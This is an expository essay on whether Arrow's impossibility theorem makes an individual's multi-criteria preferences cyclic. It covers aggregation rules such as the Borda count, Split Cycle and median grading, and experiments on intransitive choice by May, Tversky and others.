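The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that May read the theorem as an argument that people's preferences are likely to be intransitive when their criteria "pull in different directions". His case is helped by the fact that the theorem also applies to rules that look unlike voting. Suppose the flat-hunter adds daylight as a fourth criterion and lets rent decide every comparison unless the other three all rank the two flats the other way. This rule is almost a dictatorship, but it still produces a cycle if rent ranks the flats ABC, quiet ranks them CAB, and the journey and daylight rank them BCA. Rent decides the comparisons of A with B and B with C, putting A over B and B over C, but the other three criteria all rank C over A.

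But the theorem guarantees only that at least one such profile exists, and profiles of this kind can be rare. Suppose rent decides unless all of k other criteria oppose it, and every criterion ranks three options at random. Rent's ranking supports two links of a cycle in one direction and opposes the third, so a cycle requires all k of the others to support the third link, which has probability (1/2)ᵏ. Each of them is then equally likely to support the first of rent's links, the second or neither. If none of them supported one of those links, they would all oppose rent there and reverse it, so each link needs at least one supporter. The chance of a cycle is therefore

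(1/2)ᵏ × (1 − 2(2/3)ᵏ + (1/3)ᵏ).

With two other criteria, the rule is majority voting and the formula gives the familiar 1 in 18. It gives 1 in 18 again with three others, and about 1 in 540 with nine. An agent with that rule violates transitivity in principle but might never notice.

The theorem also leaves open which condition a person gives up. Someone who follows a strict priority among criteria has no cycles, and neither does someone who adds up scores, though adding scores requires more information than rankings. The theorem therefore supports a conditional version of May's claim, namely that a person who decides by rankings alone, one pair at a time, and lets no criterion always prevail will have cyclic preferences for some profile. It does not settle whether the person ever faces such a profile, a question the philosopher Susan Hurley addressed.

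### A criterion cannot change its mind

Hurley (1985, 1989) argued that Arrow's theorem does not apply to a person deliberating between conflicting moral values. A voter who prefers A to B might have preferred B to A, but a moral criterion can rank given options in only one way. Only one profile of rankings is therefore possible for any given options, so the theorem's requirement that a rule handle every profile is out of place.

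The same is true of rent. Flat A is cheaper than flat B, and B could rank higher on rent only if one of the prices changed. From Hurley's point of view, the example of the builders and the new station has the same flaw. A flat with builders next door is a different option from one without them, so the example compares two sets of options rather than two rankings of one set.

Independence compares verdicts across profiles, so with a single profile it imposes no constraint. The three criteria actually rank the flats ABC, BCA and CAB. If the agent ranks them A, C, B, the result is an ordering, and it does not violate unanimity because the criteria never all agree about a pair. No criterion is a dictator, since each disagrees with the result on some pair. There may be no good reason to rank the flats this way, but Arrow's conditions no longer exclude it.

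Arrow accepted the principle behind this reply. He wrote that if people cared only about their own consumption, a rule would need to handle only the profiles such people could have. The dispute is therefore about which profiles are possible for an agent, and Hurley's answer is more convincing for some criteria than for others. How much a person likes a district can change while the flat stays the same. The flat-hunter may also not yet know how quiet each flat is at night, so several profiles are possible as far as she can tell, though only one is correct. She then has reason to want a rule that could handle any of them, which is close to Arrow's own reason for an unrestricted domain.

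Even so, she need not accept everything that independence requires across those profiles. In 1952 the economist Ian Little raised a similar doubt about societies: if people's tastes change, there is a new world and a new order, and the new order need not resemble the old one in any particular way. For one person this seems too permissive. Learning that B is noisier than she thought gives her no reason to revise her verdict on A and C. But Arrow's independence condition also prevents her from revising that verdict if she learns that A is far noisier than C rather than slightly noisier, because quiet ranks C above A either way. She can reasonably agree that the verdict should not depend on B, but deny that it should ignore how much noisier A is than C.

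### Varied options in place of varied rankings

There are also impossibility theorems for an agent whose rankings never change. In 1976 Robert Parks and, independently, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng proved versions of Arrow's theorem for a single fixed profile. They were answering the economist Paul Samuelson, who held that Arrow's use of many profiles had no bearing on older welfare economics, which takes people's actual preferences as given. Fishburn's *Interprofile Conditions and Impossibility* (1987) surveys theorems for one profile and for many, and applies Arrow's approach to utility theory.

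These theorems replace independence with *neutrality*. If the criteria rank X against Y exactly as they rank Z against W, the agent must also rank X against Y as it ranks Z against W. So if A is better on rent, B is better on quiet, and the agent chooses A, it must choose the option with the better rent whenever the two criteria conflict.

Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, give a short proof for two criteria. It needs only three options, arranged like the earlier example in which one criterion ranks them CAB and the other BCA. Both criteria favour C over A. They divide in the same way over C and B as over A and B, with one criterion putting B last and the other putting it first. By neutrality, B must then stand in the same relation to C as to A. If B tied with both, transitivity would make C and A tie, but C is better on both criteria. So B is either below both,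 in which case the criterion that ranks it last has won a dispute, or above both, in which case the other one has. By neutrality, whichever criterion won that dispute wins them all. (Feldman and Serrano also assume that an option wins if it is better on one criterion and no worse on the other, so that the winning criterion still prevails when the other is level.)

The argument keeps every ranking fixed and relies on variety among the options, which must be more varied when there are more criteria. Feldman and Serrano give an example with three criteria that rank four options ABCD, CABD and ACDB. Majority voting gives the ordering A, C, B, D. Swapping A and B in the last ranking produces a cycle among A, B and C. The theorem needs three options that split a decisive group into criteria that rank them as P and Q did above, with the remaining criteria ranking them as R did.

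To supply all the necessary trios, Parks's version assumes at least 3ⁿ options for n criteria, or 27 for three. Feldman and Serrano require much less, because they need a suitable trio only for decisive groups. The three flats are such a trio for any two of the three criteria. Someone searching a whole city's listings has hundreds of options that differ in rent, noise and journey, so fixed rankings on each criterion do little to protect her from Arrow's result.

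### The objection to neutrality

Hurley's side can still reject neutrality. Samuelson mocked it in 1977 as "anything but reasonable", using the example of a box of 100 chocolates. Person 1 has all of them, and person 2, who is also hungry, has none. Most people would think it an improvement to move one chocolate to person 2, even though person 1 would rather keep it. But if person 2 wins that dispute, neutrality requires that person 2 win every dispute, including one over whether person 2 should have the whole box.

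The example applies almost unchanged to one person's criteria. Suppose a flat-hunter prefers a much quieter flat that costs one pound a month more. Neutrality then requires her to prefer a slightly quieter flat that costs a thousand pounds a month more, because quiet again favours the more expensive flat and rent the cheaper one. Hardly anyone who weighs rent against quiet would accept that.

Feldman and Serrano offer two replies. The first is that society could have judged the first transfer neither better nor worse, in which case neutrality makes every division of the chocolates equally good. This works for the chocolates alone but fails for an agent with more varied options, because the proof for two criteria shows that universal ties conflict with unanimity as soon as the options include a trio like A, B and C. The second is that neutrality belongs to important and widely used procedures,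 above all majority voting, and to any procedure that counts preferences without weighing their strength. That gives a society some reason to keep neutrality, but for an individual the reply assumes that she should decide by counting, which is the question at issue.

Samuelson's example is also an objection to Arrow's original conditions, because the first step of D'Antoni's proof derives a form of neutrality from them. Independence alone would let the agent choose by rent between A and B, whose rents differ a lot, and by quiet between B and C, whose rents differ little. Combining independence with unanimity and the requirement that every profile yield an ordering rules this out. If only one profile is possible, neutrality cannot be derived this way, and anyone who wants the impossibility result has to assume neutrality and defend it directly.

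The best defence is that an agent may have only rankings to go on. A person who can say that one theory is simpler than another may be unable to say how much simpler, or how much accuracy the difference is worth. She then has no equivalent of "slightly quieter" and "very much quieter", so she cannot appeal to the size of the gap to justify treating two disputes differently.

### Rival theories and mixed evidence

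Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute. Scientists compare rival theories by how well they fit the data, how simple they are and how much they explain. Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that Arrow's theorem threatens the rationality of choosing a theory by such criteria, since no acceptable rule would combine them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Michael Morreau gave a reason in 2015 to think that the theorem does not apply to theory choice, though he had shown in 2014 that single-profile theorems might sometimes apply even so.

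Hurley's point fits simplicity and scope, which cannot change unless the theory does, but new data can reverse how two unchanged theories rank on fit. Part of the profile can therefore vary, but that is not enough to bring back Arrow's result. Suppose simplicity ranks three theories ABC, scope ranks them BCA, and fit may rank them in any way. A scientist could always put C last and let the data decide between A and B. This rule always produces an ordering and satisfies independence, and no criterion is a dictator. It also respects unanimity, because simplicity and scope agree only that B is better than C. It is still a bad way to do science, since no amount of data could move C out of last place.

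If scientists have many theories to compare, the single-profile theorems are the greater threat, and neutrality is again the weak assumption. It requires scientists to treat a tiny loss of fit exactly like a disastrous one whenever the simpler theory fits worse. Someone who finds that absurd must believe that differences in fit and simplicity can be weighed against each other, at least roughly. If these differences cannot be weighed, Okasha's conclusion is more persuasive.

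Jacob Stegenga made a parallel argument in 2013, with kinds of evidence in place of criteria. He argued that Arrow's theorem limits how far scientists can combine them. Eleonora Cresto and Diego Tajer replied in 2020 that some profiles cannot occur when the voters are kinds of evidence. They appeal to confirmational holism, the view that evidence bears on a hypothesis only together with other assumptions. The physicist Pierre Duhem had pointed out an awkward consequence of this view, that a failed prediction does not reveal which assumption is wrong. Cresto and Tajer see an advantage in holism, because it restricts the possible profiles enough to block Stegenga's argument.

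To avoid Arrow's result, holism has to limit the combinations of rankings that the kinds of evidence can give for each trio of hypotheses, as the single-peaked rankings of speeds do for the driver. If every combination remained possible for even one trio, the proof above would apply to it, and one kind of evidence would always prevail in ranking those three hypotheses. Even if holism limits the combinations for every trio, the single-profile theorems still apply for anyone who also accepts neutrality.

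### An agent that keeps meeting new options

Suppose an agent compares a new set of flats every week. On Hurley's view, rent ranks each set in only one way, so no single week calls for a rule that handles every profile. But the agent needs one policy for all the weeks. If it labels the flats "first", "second" and "third" in the order of viewing, rent may rank the first flat highest this week and lowest the next. Over time the criteria can produce any profile over the labels, although no criterion has changed its ranking of any actual flat.

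The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that this reading, in which Arrow's options are labels, is not the standard one and would make some later work on social choice nonsensical. That is a good reason for welfare economists to avoid it, but the proof is equally valid on either reading, and labels describe an agent with a fixed policy and a stream of new options rather well. On this reading, if each criterion ranks the first and second flats the same way in two different weeks, independence requires the agent to rank them the same way in both, even if the first was ten pounds cheaper in one week and five hundred pounds cheaper in the other. This is neutrality again, and Samuelson's objection applies.

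So for an agent like this, Hurley's reply removes less than it first appears to. New options supply the variety that fixed criteria lack, and the question becomes whether rankings are all that should count. Those who think the theorem binds the agent must defend that premise, perhaps by arguing that the criteria have no common measure. Those who think it does not must show how the agent can compare a difference on one criterion with a difference on another, and do so consistently across all the options it meets. (Adding up weighted scores is one way, with costs of its own.)

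An observer can partly test whether a particular agent uses only its criteria's rankings of the options. The observer can offer it two flats, one cheaper and one quieter, and then widen the difference in rent, which leaves both rankings unchanged. If the agent switches to the cheaper flat, the size of the difference matters to it, and Arrow's theorem does not show that its preferences must cycle. If its choice never changes, for any pair of options and any size of difference, it uses rankings alone. Then either one criterion always prevails, or the agent's preferences will cycle somewhere among sufficiently varied options.

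## Rules that avoid the cycle and what each gives up

To avoid cycles, an agent must drop one of Arrow's conditions or use more information than rankings. Strict priority among criteria gives up Arrow's ban on dictators, with the costs already described. Single-peaked criteria rule out the profiles that produce cycles, but whether criteria are single-peaked depends on the options, so an agent can't adopt this solution at will. The remaining solutions are rules that a flat-hunter could use right away.

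### Points for places

The best-known rule that avoids the cycle is the Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. With three options, each criterion gives 2 points to the option it ranks first, 1 to the second and 0 to the last, and the agent ranks the options by their totals. Because the ranking follows numerical totals, it cannot cycle. The count also satisfies unanimity and has no dictator, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

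Suppose an agent has five criteria, of which three rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. A gets 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2, so the agent chooses B. If C becomes unavailable, the agent chooses A, because three of the five criteria favour A over B. The choice between A and B thus depends on whether C is available, even though C ranks below B on all five criteria. This happens even though majority voting produces no cycle here, since A beats each of the others by three to two.

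*Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superpositions* (2016) records this as a failure of the "outcast condition", which requires that removing rejected options not change the choice. The Borda count does satisfy monotonicity, meaning that if the chosen option moves up on some criterion and nothing else changes, the agent still chooses it.

A landlord could exploit the weakness. In the running example, the three flats tie at 3 points each. Suppose B's landlord lists a fourth flat, D, in the same building, slightly more expensive, noisier and farther from work than B, and ranking directly behind it on each criterion. Each of the original flats gains a point for every criterion on which it beats D, so B gains 3, A gains 2 and C gains 1. Adding D makes B the winner, with 6 points to A's 5, C's 4 and D's 3.

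The usual complaint about Borda's method in elections is that voters can cheat by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last. Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that two medieval advocates of the method recommended oaths before the vote. Cheating isn't a concern when the votes come from one agent's criteria, but the landlord's trick works without any false rankings.

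The economist Eric Maskin argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025) that independence is too strict because it stops a rule from responding to the strength of preferences. He would let the verdict on X and Y also depend on how many options each voter ranks between them, as a sign of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. Of the five criteria, three put A one place above B, and two put B two places above A, with C in between. That gives 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 1 in B's favour, which equals B's lead in points. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this weaker condition together with others that nearly all familiar rules satisfy.

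His proof assumes a continuum of voters, so it does not cover an agent with three criteria. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite numbers of voters by also requiring that small changes in the voters' preferences not matter too much. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) reaches a similar result for four or more options when all voters count equally. But for three options, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that satisfy Maskin's condition and are far from the Borda count.

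A more basic doubt is whether the number of flats ranked between two others on rent is a good sign of how far apart their rents are, since that number depends on what landlords happen to be offering. Ten listings within a few pounds of each other would make a small difference look large.

The Borda count also doesn't remove the cycle from choices between pairs. With only two options, it gives the same result as majority voting, so an agent that recounts for each new list still takes A over B, B over C and C over A. To avoid this, it would have to score all flats against one fixed list, such as every flat advertised that month, and keep those scores. Its choices would then be transitive, but they would depend on which flats were on that list.

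### Deleting the weakest link

Other rules keep the majority verdicts between pairs of options and overrule the narrowest ones when they form a cycle. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, propose a rule that identifies the verdicts with the smallest margin in each cycle, then discards them all at once. A margin is the number of voters on the winning side minus the number on the losing side. The remaining verdicts count as defeats, and the rule selects every undefeated option. If A beats B by 1,000 votes, B beats C by 2,000 and C beats A by 3,000, the rule discards A's win over B, and B wins. At least one option is always undefeated, because any cycle of defeats would contain a verdict with the smallest margin, which the rule would already have discarded.

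Each of the three verdicts between the flats has a margin of one. Since they all tie for the smallest margin, the rule discards all three, and the three flats tie.

Any rule that treats the voters alike, treats the options alike and never cycles must leave these options tied or uncompared, as Holliday and Kelley (2021) observe in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*. If such a rule put A over B, it would also have to put B over C and C over A, because renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three rankings, attached to different criteria. Holliday and Pacuit suggest settling such ties by lot or by a run-off in which more people may vote. The flat-hunter could do the equivalent of a run-off by adding another criterion, such as daylight.

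An agent with few criteria will often need the tie-breaker, because a three-way cycle yields a single winner only if one link is weaker than the other two. This can't happen with five equal criteria and no ties in their rankings. The three majorities would have to be at least 3, 4 and 4, a total of 11, but each criterion can agree with only two links, so the total can't exceed 10. At least seven criteria are needed. Suppose two rank the flats ABC, three BCA and two CAB. Then A beats B by 4 to 3, while B beats C and C beats A, each by 5 to 2. The rule drops A's win over B, and the agent takes B.

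Unequal weights help sooner under Split Cycle than under majority voting. Doubling the weight of rent from 20 to 40 per cent, with the rest split equally, changed no verdict under majority voting, but it changes the choice under Split Cycle. At 20 per cent, the only win left is C's over A, so B and C tie. At 40 per cent, A's win over B and B's win over C each have 70 per cent support, while C's win over A has 60 per cent, so the agent discards C's win and chooses A.

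The rule gives up part of independence. Suppose C were the worst flat on every criterion, while each criterion ranked A and B as it does now. Then A would defeat B by two to one. In the actual example A wins the same vote but does not defeat B, because the cycle casts doubt on the result. Holliday and Kelley distinguish A's advantage over B, which depends only on those two flats, from the standard that the advantage has to meet, which depends on everything else. The rule still satisfies a weaker condition that Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle*, call Coherent IIA. If X defeats Y in one profile, X must also defeat Y in any other profile where the voters rank that pair the same way, unless the second profile is more incoherent about X and Y than the first.

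So under Split Cycle, adding other options can suspend the verdict between two options but never reverse it, whereas adding C reversed one under the Borda count. With the five criteria, Split Cycle selects A whether or not C is on the list, and adding flat D to the running example leaves A, B and C tied. Removing an option can still change the winner. With the margins of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, B wins, but without C the winner is A. Holliday and Pacuit accept results like this as the right response to an electorate that contradicts itself, and one may accept them for a person too. But as a result, an agent who applies Split Cycle to two flats at a time has the same cycle as before.

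Nick Baigent proved in 1987 that if a rule relaxed independence this far but still had to produce an ordering, some voter would have a veto, meaning that Y could not defeat X whenever that voter preferred X to Y. Split Cycle avoids the veto because its defeats need not be transitive. One option can defeat a second, and the second a third, without the first defeating the third.

### Grades

An agent can keep independence if she grades the options on each criterion instead of ranking them. Suppose she grades each flat excellent, good, fair, poor or terrible on each criterion, then ranks the flats by their median grade. A flat's grades do not depend on which other flats are available, so the verdicts on pairs cannot cycle. Median grading also respects unanimity, and with three or more criteria it has no dictator. It escapes Arrow's theorem because grades carry more information than rankings.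 A flat graded good ranks above another whether the other is graded fair or terrible, but the grades record the difference. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that his theorem had not allowed for this sort of voting.

The median discards much of the extra information. If A's rent is already good, making it excellent doesn't raise A's median. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who set out the case for grading in 2007, developed a refinement called majority judgment that uses more of the grades.

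They also insisted that everyone must share a "common language" of grades, and the flats show why. Let 3 in the original table be good, 2 fair and 1 poor. Now suppose she becomes one grade more generous about rent, or one grade stricter, and changes nothing else:

| Flat | Quiet, journey | Median with usual rent grades | Median with generous rent grades | Median with strict rent grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
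| A | poor, fair | fair (rent good) | fair (rent excellent) | fair (rent fair) |
| B | good, poor | fair (rent fair) | good (rent good) | poor (rent poor) |
| C | fair, good | fair (rent poor) | fair (rent fair) | fair (rent terrible) |

The rankings on rent never change, but B goes from joint first to either sole first or last. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people's thresholds for awarding grades may differ widely, their grades contain no more information than their rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem returns. A single person has less of this problem than an electorate, because she awards all the grades herself. But she still has to mean the same thing by "good" when she grades rent as when she grades sleep, and it is not obvious what would make that true.

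### Numbers and a common unit

Cardinal scores show how large each difference is, but Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this is not enough to avoid an impossibility result. The scores must also be comparable from one person to another, or here from one criterion to another.

If a scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, scores of 3 and 1 can be halved and increased by 98.5 to become 100 and 99. Any two unequal scores can be turned into any other two in the same order. If each criterion may have its own zero and unit, and the agent's verdict must not depend on them, then only the order of two flats' scores on each criterion can matter when comparing them. Independence rules out using a third flat to fix the scale. The agent is left with rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

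The totals in the running example show how much hangs on the unit:

| Scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Rent doubled | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Quiet doubled | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Journey doubled | 8 | 7 | 9 |

Doubling any criterion's scores makes the overall ranking the same as that criterion's own. Adding up scores is therefore meaningful only once the agent has a rate of exchange, such as £40 a month for each step of quiet. Given one, a weighted sum always yields an ordering, treats each pair independently of the rest and satisfies the other conditions in their reformulated versions. (Comparing levels would do as well. An agent might pick the flat whose worst feature is least bad, which requires deciding whether a bad rent is worse than a noisy bedroom.)

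Arrow left such comparisons out because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. That objection is weaker when one person is weighing her own criteria, since the same person pays the rent and hears the traffic. But she has to work out an exchange rate between rent and quiet and stick to it. If she would pay £40 for the first step of quiet and £10 for the second, her scores can reflect that, but the rate can't change depending on which two flats she is comparing.

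### Leaving pairs undecided

An agent with no rate of exchange between its criteria can leave the difficult pairs of options unranked. Any cycle among k options includes at least one preference supported by no more than (k − 1)/k of the criteria, so a rule that ranks a pair only when a larger share agrees never produces such a cycle. This rule keeps independence and unanimity but gives up the requirement that the result be an ordering.

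Holliday and Kelley object that the threshold soon becomes impractical. With ten options it is over 90 per cent, and John Ferejohn and David Grether showed in 1974 that lowering it enough to allow more verdicts makes cycles possible again. For a person the problem comes sooner. If an agent has n equal criteria and at least n options, agreement among n − 1 criteria never exceeds the threshold, so the rule requires unanimity, as it would for someone comparing ten flats on three criteria. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved in 1977 that if a rule never cycles, satisfies independence, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support, then some voter has a veto whenever there are at least as many options as voters. Allan Gibbard had already shown that a rule whose strict preferences are transitive, though its ties need not be, gives power to an oligarchy, a group that decides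 when its members agree and in which each can block the rest.

Giving every voter a veto would paralyse an election. A flat-hunter who requires all her criteria to agree will reject any flat that is worse than another in every way, but she cannot rank the flats that people seriously consider, because each has some advantage over the others. If she has nowhere to live yet, the rule does not tell her which one to take.

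### A committee in which every member has a veto

If she already has a flat, she can treat "no verdict" as "stay put". John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his essay "Why Subagents?" that such an agent is reasonable. His example was someone who prefers whichever pizza they already hold, pepperoni or mushroom. This person never swaps, and no utility function over pizzas describes their preferences. A committee with one member for each topping would behave the same way if it accepted a swap only when both agreed. Wentworth claimed that any agent with gaps but no cycles in its preferences can be seen as a committee of this kind.

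The flat-hunter whose rent, quiet and journey each have a veto will not swap A for B, B for C or C for A. No series of swaps can return her to the same flat with less money, because she accepts only swaps that leave her no worse off on any criterion, including cost. Where she ends up depends on her path. If she starts in flat D, the poor copy of B, she will move to B and stay there, and if she starts in a poor copy of A, she will end up in A.

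Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?*, a sequel written with a co-author, argues that the committee could do better by its members' own standards. Two friends share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. John's utilities are 1 for anchovy, 2 for mushroom and 3 for pepperoni. David's are 3, 1 and 2 in the same order. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes going from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes going from anchovy to pepperoni.

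Suppose John and David start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, and one of them vetoes the only swap offered in each case. Their average utilities are 1.5 for John and 2 for David. If both give up their vetoes, mushroom becomes anchovy and anchovy becomes pepperoni. They then have anchovy and pepperoni half the time each, and their averages rise to 2 and 2.5. If they start with anchovy three-quarters of the time, the same deal leaves David worse off, at 2.25 instead of 2.5. But if John still gives up his veto and David waives his with a probability of one-third, they have anchovy as often as before, pepperoni replaces mushroom, and both gain.

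The essay concludes that a committee with such gaps has a reason to close them, and that once it has, its preferences fit a utility function. The argument applies when the committee prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. The earlier profile of two criteria, which no utility function fits, has the same pattern. Each member alone has a complete ranking. Each member's gain is measured on his own scale, so the deal needs no common unit. Choosing among the many possible deals is a bargaining problem that the essay leaves open.

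It also lists its own weaknesses. The members look ahead when they sign the deal but not when they trade, and they must agree about which offers are likely to come. Within one person, rent and quiet are criteria that can't sign a deal, so she would have to adopt it as a policy. She might do so if she expects to move often. Someone who moves house twice in her life has few swaps to average over, so she loses little by keeping the veto.

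## Cycles in human and animal choice

May tested his claim on 62 college students by asking them to choose between hypothetical marriage partners. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give the descriptions:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

The partners follow the same pattern as the three flats, with intelligence in place of rent, looks in place of quiet and wealth in place of the journey. A student who picks whichever partner is better on more criteria will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Moscati reports that the students saw the partners only in pairs and at different times, and that they could not declare a tie. Seventeen of the 62 students, or 27 per cent, chose in a cycle, all in the direction that this rule produces. Another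 21 ranked the partners from most to least intelligent, and the remaining 24 gave other orderings.

May concluded that the 17 students whose preferences cycled were following majority rule. Anyone who gave the three criteria equal votes in every comparison would have cycled, so at least 45 of the 62 students did something else.

### What the 17 cycles can show

Some later writers attributed the cycles to the ban on ties. Students who were indifferent between the partners would have had to answer at random, and random answers to three questions form a cycle a quarter of the time. If all 62 students did so, we would expect 15 or 16 cycles, close to the 17 observed. But random answers would produce the two possible cycles equally often, and the chance that 17 random cycles would all run in the predicted direction is 1 in 131,072.

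Careless slips also explain these cycles poorly. If a student ranks the partners A, B, C but slips when comparing A with B, the answers still form the ordering B, A, C. A slip between B and C also leaves an ordering. Only a slip between A and C creates a cycle, and the student's first and last choices should be the easiest pair to tell apart. Even if slips were equally likely on every pair, at most 4 students in 27 would fall into any one cycle, or about 9 of the 62.

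A changing standard explains the result much better. Suppose that each student decides every comparison on a single criterion and picks it afresh each time, using intelligence half the time, looks a third of the time and wealth a sixth of the time. Such a student chooses A over B unless looks decide, B over C unless wealth decides, and C over A unless intelligence decides. The chance of the cycle is therefore

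2/3 × 5/6 × 1/2 = 5/18,

which comes to about 17 students out of 62. Fewer than two would show the reverse cycle, and about 17 would rank the partners by intelligence, against the 21 who did. I​nvented proportions like these prove nothing about what the students did, but they show that nobody needs to count criteria to produce the result. Every answer from these imaginary students follows a perfectly consistent ranking, and only the ranking changes.

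The experiment is evidence against rules that exaggerate large differences. If the steps between the descriptions are about equal, such a rule produces the reverse cycle, which no student showed. A rule that slightly shrinks large differences would explain the observed cycle as well as a majority vote does, if the student found the partners about equally attractive overall.

### A cycle that no vote could produce

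Tversky set out to produce cycles with his threshold rule rather than a vote. His first experiment used five gambles, each with a single prize:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. He expected some people to choose between neighbours by the prize and between distant gambles by the chance of winning.

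He also screened eighteen Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the eight who mostly took the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but preferred e to a. They returned once a week for five weeks and faced every pair 20 times in all, mixed with other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers. The first participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but also chose e over a 85 per cent of the time.

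Six of the eight had cycles of this kind, if we take the option they chose more often in each pair as the one they preferred. Tversky said he was asking whether he could produce reliable cycles, and under what conditions, rather than whether people's preferences are generally transitive. His screening suits that aim, but because of it the proportion doesn't show how common cycles are.

Majority voting among criteria could not have caused these cycles. The prize and the chance of winning rank the gambles in opposite orders, so an equal vote between them ties on every pair. Adding expected value, the average payout, as a third criterion doesn't produce a cycle either, because it ranks the gambles in the same order as the chance of winning. Those two criteria would outvote the prize on every pair and give the ordering e, d, c, b, a.

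The effect of spacing supports the threshold explanation. In a separate test with 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the chances of winning were twice as far apart, and 8 did when the gaps between the prizes were narrower. One of the eight main participants said he took the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart, which is almost exactly the threshold rule. Asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he thought not but wasn't sure.

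The second experiment used three criteria, but majority voting could not have produced its cycles either. Thirty-six students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky arranged the scores so that a more able applicant was always less stable and less sociable. A majority of the criteria therefore always favoured the less able applicant. A screening test identified fifteen students who seemed to ignore small differences in ability, and he built new sets of applicants around each student's apparent threshold. These students' choices were cyclic in 30.7 per cent of the sets of three. His threshold rule predicted 30.2 per cent, and the best-fitting transitive alternative predicted 19.9 per cent.

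None of the 15 realised that their choices were cyclic, and a few denied it and asked to see the record. One of them called the threshold rule a reasonable way to choose after hearing it explained.

### Testing the count directly

Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, built options for which majority counting had to produce a cycle. They asked 98 economics students at the University of Kiel to imagine a serious disease and choose between treatments, two at a time. One of their two sets was:

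| Treatment | Chance of immediate death | Further years of life | Days of migraine a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 15 | 1 |
| B | 33% | 20 | 0 |
| C | 13% | 30 | 2 |

B beats A on years and migraine, C beats B on survival and years, and A beats C on survival and migraine. Only one of the 98 students chose in that cycle, and two did in the second set, which had the same structure. Random answers would have produced about 12 such cycles in each set.

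The students' separate choices also suggest that they weren't counting criteria. Across the two sets, they took the treatment that was better on two of the three criteria in 274 of 588 choices, or 47 per cent. If they had habitually counted, the figure would have been well above half. The reverse cycle was slightly more common, appearing in five students in one set and six in the other, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

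After a trial with 40 other students, Schmidt and Stolpe adjusted some of the numbers before the main test to make the treatments about equally attractive. The adjustments did not change how the treatments ranked on any criterion, so they would not have affected anyone who chose by counting criteria. But the choices were hypothetical, and many students had probably never had a migraine. Anyone choosing between a 13 and a 33 per cent chance of immediate death also has a strong reason to consider the size of the difference. May's descriptions, such as "intelligent" and "fairly intelligent", told his students much less about the size of the differences, and counting may be more tempting when sizes are vague. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that it is most tempting when trade-offs are hard and one option is better on, say, eleven criteria out of twelve.

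### When consistent choices look cyclic

People who face the same pair of options repeatedly don't always choose the same one. Tversky therefore said that a person prefers X to Y if they choose X more than half the time. But this definition is a majority vote with occasions as the voters, so, as in an election, it can produce a cycle even when the person's ranking on each occasion is consistent.

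Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of an academic who lets her student propose two places to meet and always picks the nearer one. She teaches beside the alumni centre on Mondays, beside the library on Wednesdays, and across the street from the coffee shop on Fridays. Over the months, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her student suspects she is irrational, but each day she ranks the places consistently by distance.

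A *random utility model* describes people like her, who follow some transitive ranking on each occasion but not always the same one. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three links in a cycle, so the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to at most 2, whatever mixture of rankings a person draws from. This limit is called the *triangle condition*. The academic's probabilities add up to exactly 2. If a colleague chose A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time each, and C over A 30 per cent of the time, the sum would be 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

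The condition also limits what an experiment like May's can prove. If people draw a new ranking for each question, the chance of any one cycle is the product of three probabilities that add up to at most 2. That product is largest when each is 2/3, which gives 8/27, or 29.6 per cent. May's figure of 27.4 per cent is just below this limit.

Five options form ten sets of three, each with two possible cycles, which gives 20 such conditions. With up to five options, if the choices meet every condition, some mixture of rankings fits them. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to the eight people in Tversky's first experiment. Six broke at least one condition, but only one person's violations were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The first participant broke six of the 20 conditions, all narrowly. The worst sum was 2.15, for a over d, d over e and e over a. With 20 choices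 per pair, an overall result like this participant's would arise by chance about a third of the time.

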